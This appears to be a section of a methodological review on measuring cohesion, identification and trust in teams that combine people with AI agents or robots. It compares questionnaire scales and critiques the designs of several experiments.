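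Neubauer and colleagues report contradictory results for the efficacy items. In their summary table, they mark these items as partly invariant at the scalar level and give a difference of 1.509 standard deviations between the two kinds of team. In the text, however, they say that the efficacy item was not scalar invariant and that the efficacy items may be too problematic to use. They also give the 1.509 figure in the text for a different set of items, about shared language, which they mark in the table as failing at the scalar level. Until someone corrects the record or repeats the study, researchers should not use either set to compare averages.

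A bigger problem is that none of the nine items covers commitment to the goal, liking the other members or wanting to stay. The two analysts ranking suppliers could agree that the agent's skills complement theirs and still not want to work with it again. Complementarity correlated only weakly with the ten-item scale, at about 0.3 for the task part and 0.2 for the social part. Morale correlated more strongly with both, at about 0.5 and 0.4. It would be safer to report complementarity and morale as separate scores than to add up the nine items and call the total cohesion.

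The wording of the items could also distort the results, because someone who agrees with everything would get the highest possible score on complementarity and the lowest on morale. Three of the nine items mention autonomous teammates, so an all-human team can't answer them as written. The researchers tested invariance between two kinds of mixed team, which does not show that the scale can be used to compare mixed teams with all-human ones.

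Above all, the cadets were rating fictional teams that they didn't belong to. Viewers can judge whether a team looks united, but cohesion scores are supposed to come from members, who know things that viewers don't and have more at stake. Neubauer and colleagues planned further experiments with a larger sample and suggested more than 500 people, each rating one scenario. No one seems to have validated the nine items in working teams since. For now, they are best treated as candidates for a pilot study.

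Larson (2021), in *Leading Teams in the Digital Age*, tested a different set of measures, first with imagined teams and then with live ones. In the first step, 365 online workers each watched a video of a robot, imagined it joining a team they had once been on, and answered draft items. Larson then used the refined measures with 63 laboratory teams, which completed one round of problem-solving and creative tasks on their own and two more with "Vero", an AI teammate that a person secretly operated. These measures cover how a team adapts to an agent, so they can't replace a cohesion scale, but the Army items could be tested in the same two steps.

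### Perceived cooperativity and teaming

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, published in April 2026, Christiane Attig and colleagues introduced two scales for people who have just worked with an AI agent. Respondents rate every item from 1 ("completely disagree") to 6 ("completely agree"). Each scale also has a version for human partners, with "the person" in place of "the agent".

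The Perceived Cooperativity Scale is about the partner's behaviour. It draws on joint activity theory, which holds that people who depend on each other need shared knowledge and the ability to predict and redirect each other. Earlier theorists had listed eight characteristics of a good partner, such as making its intentions obvious, knowing its own limits and accepting guidance. Attig and colleagues turned these into 15 items that begin "I had the feeling that", such as "the agent kept me informed about its actions" and "the agent was dependable". They later dropped an item about whether the agent noticed that the partners' approaches differed, because it didn't fit well with the others.

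The Teaming Perception Scale is about the experience of being in a team. It draws on evolutionary theory, where cooperating means bearing a cost so that someone else benefits, and on philosophical accounts of shared action. It has nine items, three for each facet:

- **Team:** for example, "The agent and I were a team" and "The agent and I supported each other".
- **Self:** for example, "I supported the agent" and "I put aside my own goals in favor of the agent".
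- **Partner:** for example, "The agent supported me" and "The agent put aside its goals in favor of me".

Attig and colleagues tested the scales in three studies with a total of 409 people:

- 94 students played the card game Hanabi with a human partner and two artificial ones.
- 182 people recruited online checked the facts in encyclopedia articles with four versions of a chatbot. One version simply helped, one also added sources, one also simplified the text against the user's wishes and one didn't help with the facts at all.
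- 133 electric car drivers rated Tesla's trip planner, but only for cooperativity, because the researchers thought the planner had too little agency for anyone to feel part of a team with it.

In Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to build sequences of cards together. One artificial partner followed rules derived from how people play. The other had learned through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, with the rule-based agent as its partner. Agents that learn with one partner often play badly with anyone else. The students played two games with each partner before rating it.

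| Average rating (1 to 6) | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Learned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming perception, all nine items | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Team facet | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Self facet | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Partner facet | 4.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

Both scales clearly separated the learned agent from the other two partners. The gap between the human and the rule-based agent was much smaller, and it was statistically significant for cooperativity but not for teaming perception as a whole. After the games but before the ratings, the students found out whether each partner had been a person or an AI, so some of this small gap may come from their general opinions of people and machines.

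The self facet barely changed from partner to partner. Students may have rated their own supportiveness generously, or they may have been right, since Hanabi requires cooperation. Either way, including these three items makes the overall score less sensitive to a change of partner. Between the human and the learned agent, the team facet fell by 1.9 points but the overall score by only 1.2. The self facet was also unreliable, with an average alpha of 0.55, compared with 0.91 for the team facet and 0.77 for the partner facet. Attig and colleagues recommend reporting the three facets separately, and a researcher with little time could reasonably use the team facet alone.

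In the Hanabi study, the students also rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, which is a good way to find unsuitable items. Their confidence was unusually low for the item on whether the agent had put aside its goals. This makes sense because partners in Hanabi share a goal, so neither has anything to put aside. Confidence ratings in a pilot study could reveal an unclear item before respondents start skipping it.

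Attig and colleagues did not report tests of metric or scalar invariance, and the Army study was stronger on this point. They fitted the same models separately to the answers about each partner and then compared the averages. The human and agent versions may not be comparable even though their wording matches. Respondents may take "the person was dependable" to be about effort and good faith, but "the agent was dependable" to be mostly about whether the software worked. A shift in meaning alone is unlikely to explain the large gap between the two artificial partners, but it could explain the gap of 0.4 between the human and the rule-based agent.

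### Teaming or competence?

People may feel they are in a team with an agent simply because it is good at the job. Attig and colleagues had participants in the Hanabi and chatbot studies rate how competent their partner was. Across the seven sets of ratings, competence had an average correlation of 0.74 with cooperativity, 0.66 with the team facet and 0.68 with the partner facet. The highest correlation with cooperativity was 0.84, for human partners.

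A correlation of 0.74 means that the two measures share about 55% of their variation (0.74 squared). No questionnaire is perfectly reliable, so even two scales that measured the same thing would probably correlate at only around 0.9. Cooperativity could still be somewhat distinct from competence, but not by much. The learned agent being worse than the others can't explain the correlation, because the researchers calculated it separately for each partner.

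The researchers had expected a strong correlation between cooperativity and competence, since a partner has to be capable to help. They also note that people filled in all the questionnaires in one sitting, which can make answers more alike than they should be. Both points are fair, but the correlations with measures that were supposed to be less closely related, such as warmth (0.57) and usefulness (0.53), were also high, as would be expected if a general impression of the partner, good or bad, had influenced every answer. They could have checked whether the cooperativity and competence items form separate groups when analysed together, but they did not report doing so.

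A better test would vary competence and cooperation independently. Suppose the analysts work with two agents whose notes on the suppliers are equally accurate, but only one takes account of corrections. If the cooperativity scale measures something other than competence, the two agents' scores on it should differ while their competence ratings stay about the same. In an ordinary study, the researcher should at least include a short competence scale and check whether the difference in teaming remains after controlling for competence.

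It would also help to compare the ratings with how well the pairs played, as a 2021 experiment with Hanabi did. Attig and colleagues leave this comparison with objective results to future research.

The trip planner study shows why the two scales aren't interchangeable. The drivers' answers to the cooperativity items were highly consistent (alpha = 0.91), even though the researchers did not consider the planner capable of being a teammate. People can therefore give coherent ratings of how cooperative software is without feeling that they are in a team with it.

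### Teammate-likeness

Wynne and Lyons (2018) were more interested in when people see a machine as a teammate instead of a tool. They proposed that this perception has six parts:

- the agent seems able to act on its own
- it seems to mean well
- its work and the person's work depend on each other
- it builds a relationship beyond the task
- it communicates richly
- it and the person seem to understand the task in the same way

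In an early test of a 65-item scale based on this definition, 232 people recruited online rated the most advanced technology they used at work or in daily life. The researchers dropped 16 items and kept 49 for further testing. They analysed each of the scale's six parts separately, so they could identify items that fitted poorly within a part, but not whether the items really divide into six parts. *Will human-autonomy teaming (HAT) mean that AI will be viewed more as…* later applied the same framework to conversational AI by having participants judge simulated conversations.

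The scale is useful for checking whether people saw an agent as a teammate, which affects how they interpret "we" and "our team" in other questionnaires. It shouldn't be used to measure cohesion, since an analyst could regard the agent as a real teammate and still dislike being on the team. An agent may also score higher for friendliness that has nothing to do with the work, because relationship-building is one of the scale's six parts.

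### Comparing the three

| | Army scale | Cooperativity and teaming scales | Teammate-likeness scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people rate | The whole team | One partner, or the pair | The agent |
| Length | Nine recommended items | 14 and nine items | 49 items after the early test |
| Who tested it | 294 cadets watching fictional teams | 409 people, all rating a partner or system they had used | 232 people rating a technology they used |
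| Evidence of invariance | Good for morale, mixed for complementarity, weak for the other two items | No metric or scalar tests reported | None from the early test |
| Version for human partners | No, and three items mention autonomous teammates | Yes | No |
| Main weakness | Omits commitment, liking and belonging | Overlaps heavily with competence | Measures a view of the agent, not a bond with the team |

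For a team of one person and one agent, the team facet of the Teaming Perception Scale is the best choice of these. It has only three items, it is reliable, and it was tested on people who had worked with the partner they rated. It is less suitable for a larger team, because "The agent and I were a team" leaves out everyone else. The two analysts could both agree with that statement because they feel close to the agent, even if they have hardly spoken to each other. A researcher studying a larger team could use the team facet to measure each person's tie to the agent, but would still need a scale such as the Perceived Cohesion Scale for the team as a whole.

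## Comparing cohesion and identification in mixed and all-human teams

People usually report less cohesion and weaker identification when a team includes an AI or a robot than when all its members are human. The gap ranges from undetectable to very large, depending on whether people imagined the team or worked in it, what the machine did, and whom the questions were about.

### What each design can show

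Imagined scenarios are the cheapest option. Researchers describe a team, randomly vary one detail, such as whether a new colleague is a person or a robot, and ask participants how they would feel about being on the team. If the average answers for each version differ by more than chance would explain, that detail is the likely cause. But participants are predicting their feelings about work they haven't done, and they have to imagine most of what the machine is like.

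In a live-team study, participants work with a real AI and then rate their own team. This is closer to what an employer wants to know, but adding a real AI can also change how the team communicates. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), an AI took over one of the piloting roles. All-human teams talked more often and for longer than mixed teams, and in the mixed teams the AI talked more than the people did. If a mixed team like this reports low cohesion, its members may dislike having an AI on the team, or they may have hardly spoken to each other.

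Researchers can also keep a teammate's behaviour the same and change only what participants believe the teammate is. All 46 teams in *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* were all human, but in two conditions the researchers led participants to believe that their teammates were autonomous agents. In interviews afterwards, participants described their teams differently depending on the condition. This design isolates the effect of the label well, but not perfectly, because if participants are curt with a supposed AI, the person playing it may become curt too.

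When a study deceives participants about which teammates are AI, researchers need to ask at the end whether participants believed it. Participants are unlikely to identify AI teammates from behaviour alone. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), where some teams had undisclosed AI members, participants recognised 31% of the AI teammates and mistook 28% of the human ones for AI.

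The most informative design would vary belief and behaviour independently. Suppose average cohesion came out like this:

| | Participants believe it is a person | Participants believe it is an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Teammate is a person | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Teammate is an AI | 4.6 | 4.1 |

In these invented figures, the label lowers the score by 0.5 points and the behaviour lowers it by 0.9. A study with only the top-left and bottom-right groups would show a gap of 1.4 points, but not how much of it came from each cause.

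### Early experiments with computers and robots

In 1996, Clifford Nass, B. J. Fogg and Youngme Moon tried to make people feel that they were on a team with a computer by giving both a shared team label and by telling people that they and the computer depended on each other. The label had no effect. People who thought they depended on the computer saw themselves as its teammates, considered it more similar to themselves and were more open to its influence.

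Later, noise-blast experiments by Marlena Fraune and colleagues showed that people would side with a robot teammate against human opponents. Neither these experiments nor the earlier work by Nass and colleagues showed whether a team with a machine in it feels as united as a team without one. The earlier work compared different ways of working with a computer, and Fraune's participants had a rival team to beat.

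Nass became more doubtful, and in 2007 he and Victoria Groom predicted that robots "will be rejected from human teams" because robots lack a sense of self and humanlike mental models. *Sharing a work team with robots* (Savela, Kaakinen and colleagues, 2020) quotes this prediction and then tests how robots affect identification with a work team.

### Imagined robot colleagues

For their first study, they recruited 1,003 participants in the United States online in January 2019. Each participant imagined starting a new job in a team of five, chosen on merit. The other members were four people, three people and a robot, or four robots. Participants then answered the 14 identification items by Leach and colleagues on a scale from 1 to 7.

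| The other four members | Identification (all items) | Self-investment | Resemblance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | 4.88 | 4.92 | 4.76 |
| Three people and a robot | 4.67 | 4.72 | 4.53 |
| Four robots | 3.85 | 4.07 | 3.30 |

A single robot lowered identification by about 0.2 points, and four robots lowered it by one point. The effect of a single robot was statistically significant but so small that an employer might never notice it.

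The resemblance items fell most, by almost 1.5 points with four robots. Some of this drop is probably people describing the team accurately. A person on a team with four robots can disagree with the item "Members of this team have a lot in common with each other" without feeling any less attached to the team. The fall of 0.85 in self-investment, which covers a person's bond with the team, their satisfaction and the team's importance to them, is therefore a better estimate of how much their feelings would change.

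Savela and colleagues suspected that being in the minority made things worse, since people in a small subgroup often feel that their identity is under threat. Their first study could not test this properly. Going from one robot to four put humans in the minority, but it also added three robots and removed every human colleague. The averages fit a steady decline about as well as a sudden drop, because they fell by 0.21 points with the first robot and by about 0.27 points for each of the next three.

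The second study, with 969 new participants, therefore replaced the one-robot team with a team of two people (including the participant) and three robots. Humans were in the minority in both robot conditions, but in one the participant had a human colleague. Savela and colleagues concluded from the two studies that being in a human minority threatens people's identity within the team.

That conclusion is plausible, but neither study included a team of three people and two robots. Comparing that team with one of two people and three robots would be the most direct test of the minority effect, since replacing one person with a robot would put people in the minority. Researchers could run the same comparison in live teams. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* describes an emergency-response simulation with all-human teams, teams of two people and an AI, and teams of one person and two AIs, but it measured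 perceived team cognition rather than identification. According to *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, teams in which humans are the minority can have less trust and weaker shared knowledge.

Among participants who imagined robot colleagues, a positive attitude to robots was more strongly associated with identification than any personality trait was. Having used a robot before was not significantly associated with identification, but only 30% of participants said they had used one. The rest had to rely on films, news and guesswork, so one person may have pictured a factory arm and another a talking android. These results are a much better guide to how people in 2019 felt about the idea of robot colleagues than to how an analyst feels after a month of reading an agent's notes.

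### A third member joins a pair

A laboratory experiment with 67 teams provides better evidence because participants did the work. It first appeared as a preprint, *Unveiling Team Emergent States in the Age of Human-AI Teaming*. The *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction* has since published it, according to *When AI joins a team, team dynamics change* (2026), a notice from the German research centre RC Trust. Greta Ontrup of RC Trust co-wrote the paper.

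Two people worked on a creative brainstorming task for 20 minutes, then either a third person or an AI joined them for a second 20-minute round. The final sample was 134 people, two per team, so the analysis seems to have used only the original pair's answers. This makes the comparison fairer, since an AI newcomer has no feelings about the team to report.

Cohesion and team identification were lower in the teams that an AI had joined than in the all-human teams. Psychological safety, members' sense that they can speak up without risk, did not differ significantly. Participants in the mixed teams also identified less with the AI than with their human teammate.

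The lower scores could mean that the AI made the teams less united or that adding a person made them more united. For example, if every pair starts with a cohesion of 5.0, a gap of 0.4 appears whether the score falls to 4.6 with an AI and stays at 5.0 with a person, or stays at 5.0 with an AI and rises to 5.4 with a person. In the second case, the AI does no harm, but the pair misses the benefit of adding a person. Measuring cohesion after both rounds would distinguish these cases, as would a third group of pairs that nobody joined.

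The researchers also found that self-rated team performance and team trust mediated the effect. Mediation here means that adding an AI would lower people's opinion of the team's work and their trust in the team, which would make the team feel less united. If so, an AI with better ideas might close much of the gap.

But the experimenters randomly assigned only the newcomer, not people's opinions of the team's performance. Members who felt less united for some other reason might have judged the work more harshly. A stronger test would give some mixed teams a good AI and others a mediocre one.

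The result for psychological safety is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of team were equally safe. With about 33 teams of each kind, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 0.7 standard deviations between team averages, so it could easily miss a difference half that size. It is also possible that people don't worry about looking foolish in front of an AI, which makes up for some other discomfort.

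*My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates* (Georganta and Ulfert, 2024) also compares AI and human teammates, but its subject is trust.

### The same bot with two labels

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put 236 people into groups of three, each with a bot as the fourth player. They changed only the bot's label, telling some groups that it was a person and others that it was an AI, and found no significant difference in cohesion.

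The groups played ten rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player had 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared account. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. A player therefore got back only 0.375 of each token they contributed, while the group gained. The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the previous round's average.

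Afterwards, participants rated cohesion, trust and fairness about the same whichever label the bot had. Their contributions were also very similar. For contributions, the researchers ran an equivalence test, which checks whether any difference is too small to matter. They had set the limit at five tokens, and the test ruled out a larger effect of the label.

The researchers did not run an equivalence test on the cohesion ratings, which came from only two or three questions. Nearly one in five participants (44) said they had doubted the make-up of their group, but excluding them did not change the conclusion about contributions.

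The label may have mattered so little because players couldn't tell what the bot had done. They saw only the group's total contribution and couldn't talk to the bot or to each other. In the brainstorming experiment, by contrast, the AI took part in the work. The two results are compatible if people react mostly to what an AI does and only slightly to knowing that it is there, but the tasks were too different to show whether this is true. A researcher could test it by letting some groups see each player's contribution.

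Liang, Banks and Gou, in *Persistence, Emergence, and Fadeout*, used a similar design to study a different kind of identity. They asked 43 students to run a simulated manufacturing business with teammates who appeared on screen as either people or robots. Before and after the simulation, the students listed the identities most important to who they were and to the job of manager. Some identities persisted, while others emerged or faded after the students worked with the AI teammates. The sample is small, so the findings are only suggestive, but an AI could change how an analyst thinks of her own job without changing how strongly she identifies with the team, and a team identification scale would not measure that change.

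### Calling the AI a teammate

Employers can change what they call an AI more easily than how people feel about it. Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment is easy to misread on this point because it has one finding about the role the researchers assigned to the AI and another about the role participants thought it had.

After exclusions, Hoffmann and colleagues had 217 participants. About 150 read about an AI and the rest about a human assistant. On the 100-point scale from tool to teammate, those who read about an AI "tool" rated it 27.7 on average and those who read about an AI "teammate" rated it 30.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The assigned role had no significant direct effect on cohesion either.

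The strong relationship was between cohesion and the role that participants perceived the AI to have. The researchers write in their summary that perceiving AI as a teammate "leads to higher team cohesion", but the data can't show that, because only the description people read was randomly assigned, not how they saw the AI. Someone who already likes AI may for that reason call it a teammate, trust it and report a good relationship with it. Trust correlated at about 0.6 with both teammate perception and cohesion, which fits this explanation.

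The descriptions failed to change perceived roles, so the experiment doesn't show that those roles are unimportant. A pilot study could have detected this failure before the main study. To test an effect on cohesion, researchers would need two descriptions that produce clearly different ratings on the tool-to-teammate scale.

Calling an AI a "teammate" can also have opposing effects. In a scenario experiment with 505 American students, those who read about an AI "teammate" credited it with more capacity to plan and to feel than those who read about an AI "tool". Students who saw it as more capable of planning also tended to find it more useful. But among students who credited the AI with equally humanlike abilities, those who had read "teammate" found it less useful and were less keen to work with it. These effects can partly cancel out, so the overall difference may be small even when each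 effect is larger. The experiment measured willingness to use the AI, not cohesion, but studies of cohesion could have the same problem.

Müller, Graf and colleagues (2025), in *Is it me or is it us*, varied the agent's autonomy instead of what people called it. Each of their 94 participants worked with an agent that had no, partial and high autonomy in turn. Team identity was higher with partial autonomy than with none, and participants saw the agent as more of a team member. High autonomy brought no further increase. In their comments, participants suggested that once an agent has some autonomy, collaboration and humanlike cues matter more than additional independence.

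The researchers found no difference in team perceptions between partial and high autonomy, so a plateau is a safer description than the inverted U in the paper's highlights, which say perceptions fell again at high autonomy. Every participant tried all three levels of autonomy, so differences between people could not distort the comparison, but participants may have noticed what was changing and guessed what the researchers expected. The experiment also doesn't show how close even the best agent came to a human teammate.

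### Identifying with the people, the AI or the whole team

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions from the same feelings if they change the referent, meaning whom a survey item asks about. Suppose an analyst on a mixed team rates her identification with her human colleague at 6 out of 7 and with the agent at 3. On an all-human team, she would rate each of her two colleagues at 5. If "my team" makes her think of both other members equally, she might give the mixed team 4.5 and the all-human team 5. If it makes her think only of people, she would give the mixed team 6, which is higher than the all-human team's 5.

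Participants in the 67-team experiment identified less with the AI than with their human teammate. This could explain the lower team identification even if the two people were as close as ever, in which case the team has gained a member that nobody is attached to. An employer would also want to know whether the two people have grown apart, because the AI may have taken over the conversations that kept them close.

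Another problem with comparing the AI to the human teammate is that the AI was new. Participants had already worked with their human teammate for 20 minutes when the AI joined, and they might have identified less with a human newcomer too. A fair comparison would be between the AI and a human who joined at the same point.

Whether a question asks about oneself or one's partner can matter even in a team of two. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig and colleagues expected people's ratings of how much they supported an AI to depend mainly on their own motivation and priorities. They expected ratings of how much the AI supported them to depend more on what they thought of the AI. If so, a study that asked people only about the support they gave could miss a difference that questions about their partner's support would reveal.

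People can also include the AI in the team without regarding it as a teammate. Participants in Mutzner and colleagues' study agreed that the AI was part of the team but saw it more as a tool. When machines outnumber people, the people may identify less with the team but more with "the humans on this team", and a whole-team score doesn't measure identification with that subgroup separately.

Hoffmann and colleagues used the RoBoCo scale, which measures cohesion between people and robots, with items about the AI itself. Their average of 3.7 out of 7 can't be compared with a cohesion score for an ordinary office team because it describes a relationship with a single, imaginary team member.

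A study that compares mixed and all-human teams should repeat the same few items for each referent. Different questions then call for different comparisons:

| Question | Ratings to compare |
|---|---|
| Do people identify less with an AI newcomer than with a human one? | Identification with the newcomer, in mixed and all-human teams |
| Does an AI weaken the bond between existing colleagues? | Identification with the original teammate, before and after the newcomer arrives, in both kinds of team |
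| Do people identify less with the team as a whole? | Identification with the whole team, after instructions that name every member, including the AI |

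## Measuring trust separately from cohesion

Researchers often measure trust when they want to know how united a mixed team is. One reason is that questionnaires about trust in machines have existed for decades, while cohesion scales for mixed teams are new. *Human–Autonomy Teaming: Team Trust Metrics* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of pairs of cadets who operated a simulated robotic vehicle. The researchers knew of no validated cohesion scale for such teams and used a questionnaire on team readiness that Army researchers had written. Other researchers treat trust and cohesion as the same thing. For example, *Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle* (Crowell, Forster and colleagues, 2023) uses the phrase "team trust (cohesion)" when discussing soldiers' ratings of cohesion.

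Combining trust and cohesion in one measure is misleading because people can have either without the other. An analyst may copy the agent's supplier notes straight into the ranking because the notes have always been right, yet feel little attachment to the agent. Her colleague may love being on the team, agent included, but reread every bid because the agent once got a delivery date wrong. An employer who wants to know whether people will stay on the team should ask about cohesion, while one who worries about missed mistakes needs to know about trust and about what people do with the agent's work.

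### What the trust scales measure

In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known scale for trust in machines. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) explains that Jian and colleagues had people rate how closely various words were related to trust and to distrust. The two sets of ratings were almost mirror images, so they concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of one dimension.

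The scale has 12 statements, each rated from 1 to 7. The first five, such as "the system is deceptive", are about distrust, and the other seven, such as "the system has integrity", are mostly about trust. Under the original scoring, a researcher subtracts each distrust rating from 8 and adds up all 12 numbers.

Combining trust and distrust items into a single score can hide differences between people. Suppose an analyst is impressed by the agent but also wary of it, so she gives it 6 on all seven trust items and 5 on all five distrust items. The distrust items are reverse-scored, so each 5 counts as a 3, and her average is (7 × 6 + 5 × 3) / 12, or 4.75. A colleague who is neither impressed nor worried gives it 4 on the trust items and 2 on the distrust items, and his average is 4.83. Their scores are nearly the same, although an employer would want to treat them differently.

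Wright and colleagues used factor analysis to look for groups of items, called factors, whose answers rise and fall together. They analyzed 503 questionnaires completed by 91 people in six Army studies, in which participants worked with an agent to find targets. The items formed two factors, trust and distrust. With the distrust items reversed, the factors correlated at 0.56, or at 0.69 when only each person's first questionnaire was used. Trust and distrust are therefore related, but a person's score on one only roughly predicts their score on the other.

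It is less clear that the two groups of items reflect different feelings. All five distrust items are negative and come first, so some people may answer negative statements differently, or start paying less attention halfway through. Wright and colleagues have some evidence against this. In a study with 20 participants, ratings of the agent's reliability correlated significantly with the trust items in all four trials but with the distrust items in only one. But careless answers to the negative items would produce the same pattern. A study that shuffled the items and reworded some of them would be a better test.

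The twelfth item, on familiarity with the system, fitted worst. This isn't surprising, since people can be familiar with a system without trusting it. An analyst may know an agent well because she has spent a month correcting it.

Other trust scales measure different things. *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs* (Yamani, Long and colleagues, 2024) compared the Jian scale with one by Chancey and colleagues, which has separate factors for a system's performance, its process (how it works) and its purpose (what it is for). The two scales were only weakly related. Two studies that report "trust in the AI" may therefore disagree because they used different questionnaires.

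Kristin Schaefer, who led the cadet study, developed a scale for robots called the Trust Perception Scale-HRI. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, act consistently or malfunction. The full version has 40 items, some of them about whether the robot is a good teammate. A 14-item version is mostly about how well the robot works and communicates. The short version is better for a study that also measures cohesion, because the teammate items could make the two scores correlate even if trust and cohesion were unrelated.

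The *Human Robot Interaction (HRI) Trust Scale* has a similar problem. It includes the items "Team coordination is dependable" and "Team communication is reliable". A researcher can't use it to find out whether trusting teams coordinate better, since part of the trust score is based on opinions about coordination.

### An AI in teams of two and three

In *Would you trust an AI team member?*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) distinguished trust in a teammate from trust in the team. They also divided trust in a teammate into cognitive trust, which comes from judging the teammate competent and reliable, and affective trust, which comes from emotional closeness. They ran one experiment with 247 pairs and another with 106 teams of three.

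The participants, mostly students, designed a fitness app by text chat, first for one age group and then for another. For each version, they chose one of three options for each of six features. Each member had information that the others lacked, so they had to share it to choose well.

In every team, a participant played the software developer. In about half the teams, the researchers told everyone that the developer was an AI. Developers in both kinds of team practised the same writing style, which included sticking to the facts and avoiding emotion, so the experiments mostly tested the effect of calling the developer an AI.

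These are the average ratings from the other members:

| | Pairs with an "AI" | All-human pairs | Threes with an "AI" | All-human threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust in the developer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.25 | 3.93 | 3.95 |
| Affective trust in the developer (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.51 | 3.21 | 3.44 |
| Identification with the team (up to 7) | 4.66 | 5.23 | 5.30 | 5.28 |

In pairs, cognitive trust and identification were significantly lower with an "AI", but affective trust was not. Team trust was 3.80 with an "AI" and 4.00 without, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.06). In threes, none of these measures differed significantly, and team trust was almost the same with or without an "AI". The label did not significantly affect task performance in pairs or threes.

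Georganta and Ulfert suggest that someone alone with an AI may find it hard to see the two of them as one group, and that another person's presence makes this easier. They also suggest that people may expect more of an AI and be disappointed. The AI in their experiments had no voice or body, so participants in the larger teams may have thought more about its role than about the fact that it was an AI.

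The meaning of "my team" may also have changed with team size. In a pair, the team is the respondent and one partner, so rating the team is almost the same as rating the partner, and the two ratings correlated at 0.82. In teams of three, average trust in the other members correlated with team trust at only 0.42, although the researchers measured trust in the members earlier than team trust, which would lower the correlation somewhat.

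But the results don't establish that team size matters. The gap in cognitive trust was 0.30 points in pairs and 0.02 in threes. The published averages and standard deviations give a difference of 0.28 between these gaps, with a standard error of about 0.16. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time. The experiment with threes also had fewer than half as many teams. It had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 0.55 standard deviations, but the gap in cognitive trust in pairs was only about 0.36 standard deviations.

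In teams of three, team trust may also have been hard to detect because teammates barely shared it. The researchers averaged the ratings of the two members who weren't developers. The intraclass correlation, which is near 1 if teammates agree and teams differ, was only 0.11 for team trust and not significantly above zero. One member's rating was therefore a poor predictor of the other's, and the average of the two is a noisy measure of anything the team has in common.

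The drop in pairs is harder to interpret because the participants who played the AI also trusted their human partners less than the developers in all-human pairs trusted theirs (3.57 against 3.85). They also saw their partners as less trustworthy and less similar to themselves. They knew their partners were human, so suspicion of machines can't explain this. As in any study that changes only the label, the designers may have been curt with a supposed AI, or pretending to be a machine may have made the participants feel distant. Either could have changed the conversations and therefore the designers' trust.

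Georganta and Ulfert conclude that an AI label lowered trust in pairs by making the partner seem less trustworthy, not less similar. This conclusion is tentative because the effect through trustworthiness in their model is small, with a confidence interval that barely excludes zero, and they report a correlation of 0.01 between team type and perceived trustworthiness.

Anyone who reuses the paper's questionnaire should also check how its items are grouped. The paper's example of a cognitive trust item is about freely sharing "ideas, feelings, and hopes", but that item measures affective trust in Daniel McAllister's original scale.

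### From trust in members to trust in the team

An analyst may trust her colleague but not the agent, and researchers have begun to model how much she then trusts the team. *Trust in the Team as a Function of Trust in Individual Agents* (2025) presents such a model and validates a scale, and *From Parts to Whole* (2025) examines how trust in AI and trust in humans affect trust in the whole system.

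A simple model is a weighted average:

*T*(team) = *w* × *T*(agent) + (1 − *w*) × *T*(colleague)

Here *T* is trust and *w* is the weight given to the agent. Suppose the analyst rates her trust in the agent at 3 out of 7 and her trust in her colleague at 6. If both count equally, her trust in the team is 4.5. If *w* is 0.7 because the agent reads all the bids, it is 3.9. She might instead judge the team by its weakest member, in which case her trust in the team is 3.

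If team trust is a weighted average of trust in each member, a very reliable colleague can make up for a poor agent, but if it depends on the weakest member, it won't rise until that agent improves. To tell these models apart, a researcher has to measure trust in each member and in the team separately, and then change how trustworthy one member is. *Measuring Trust in a Simulated Human Agent Team Task* describes a search-and-rescue simulation that would suit this, in which one person works with two groups of agents and trust is measured in single agents, in each group and in the whole team.

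Teammates also influence each other's trust in an agent. *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) models teams with several people and several robots, and distinguishes a person's direct experience of a robot from indirect experience through teammates. An analyst who has never seen the agent make a mistake may stop trusting it because her colleague has seen one. Teammates' trust ratings are therefore not independent, and a researcher who treats them as if they were will be overconfident.

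Any of these models needs a sensitive questionnaire, meaning one whose scores change when trust changes. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) raises the concern that surveys developed for people or for automation may not capture what is specific to mixed teams. The same proceedings contain a corrigendum, which anyone citing the paper's results should also read.

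Wright and colleagues' data show that scoring can affect sensitivity too. Their 20 participants worked with an agent that classified people as threats or not. The combined 12-item score was significantly lower when participants had to fill in gaps in the agent's reasoning themselves than when the agent filled them in. With separate scores for trust and distrust, the fall in trust narrowly missed significance and distrust did not change significantly. Wright and colleagues recommend separate scores, which give a fuller picture, but the combined score detected this change more clearly. A researcher should decide before the study which score will test the main hypothesis, and report the others as well.

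### Heartbeats, pupils and speech

Questionnaires interrupt the work, so the US Army has looked for signs of trust that researchers can record continuously. Crowell and colleagues analysed about 300 physiological and behavioural measures from seven soldiers. Over two weeks, the soldiers crewed a simulated armoured vehicle and two robotic ones, using software that helped them spot targets and share information. After each mission, they filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted the technology and each other.

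Some of the measures were related to trust. Soldiers spoke more when they trusted their teammates more (a correlation of 0.20). They also spoke more negatively (−0.20), perhaps because they felt comfortable complaining. The researchers had predicted the opposite. When soldiers trusted the automation more, they used fewer adjectives (−0.22), possibly because they expected the shared displays to describe the situation for them. These results suggest that trust in people and trust in machines affect conversation differently.

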